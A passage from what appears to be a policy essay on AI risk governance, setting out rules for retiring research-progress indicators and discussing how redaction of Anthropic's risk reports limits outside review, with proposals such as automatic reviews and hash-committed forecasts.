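| One forecast falls outside its 95 percent interval | Low readings no longer count as reassurance; the company runs a new trial within 90 days |
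| Two of four successive forecasts fall outside | The company retires the indicator |
| Four forecasts together do no better than ignoring the indicator | The company retires the indicator |
| The auditor's recount differs by more than 5 percent | The company suspends the indicator until it can explain the difference |
| Pay, promotion or model training comes to depend on the indicator | A held-out indicator replaces it |

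If errors in successive forecasts were independent, a sound indicator would have about a 1.4 percent chance of missing at least twice in four forecasts, so the rule would rarely discard one for that reason.

A company must not retire an indicator without putting something in its place. It should name the replacement in advance and, until the replacement is ready, either measure research progress directly or keep the precaution in place. It can also retire an indicator for one use before another. After model 14, for example, a flat code count would no longer show that research had not sped up, but a sudden jump would still be worth investigating.

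The FDA removes surrogates from its table when later trials fail to confirm the expected benefit. That keeps drug companies from using them, but readers of the table cannot see which ones failed or why. AI companies would do better to leave retired indicators in the register and explain why they were retired, since a rival may be about to adopt one of them.

### What redaction does to outside checks

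Almost all of this depends on data that companies prefer to keep private. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact public risk reports for legal reasons and to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Anthropic says it will acknowledge each redaction and aim to justify it briefly. Readers can still learn a report's conclusion but be unable to check the reasons for it, as happened with METR's heavily redacted assessment.

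The main remedy is the outside reviewers who see the private version. Under the policy, they must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewers' own disagreements with the company. However, the review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold, so an indicator that reads too low could prevent the review that would have exposed the error. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review before Anthropic reaches that conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR access this year without first declaring that it had crossed the threshold. An automatic review at a fixed date would protect better because it would not depend on the indicator under review.

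At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the unredacted reports and can raise concerns anonymously. They know the work well, but they are checking their own employer.

Companies could let outsiders check more while still protecting most of their secrets. The definition of an indicator seldom reveals how to build a better model, so there is little reason to redact it. A company can release older data once rivals have nothing to gain from them. It can also record a forecast in a file, keep the file private, and publish its cryptographic hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. When the company later releases the file, anyone can check it against the hash and compare the forecast with what happened.
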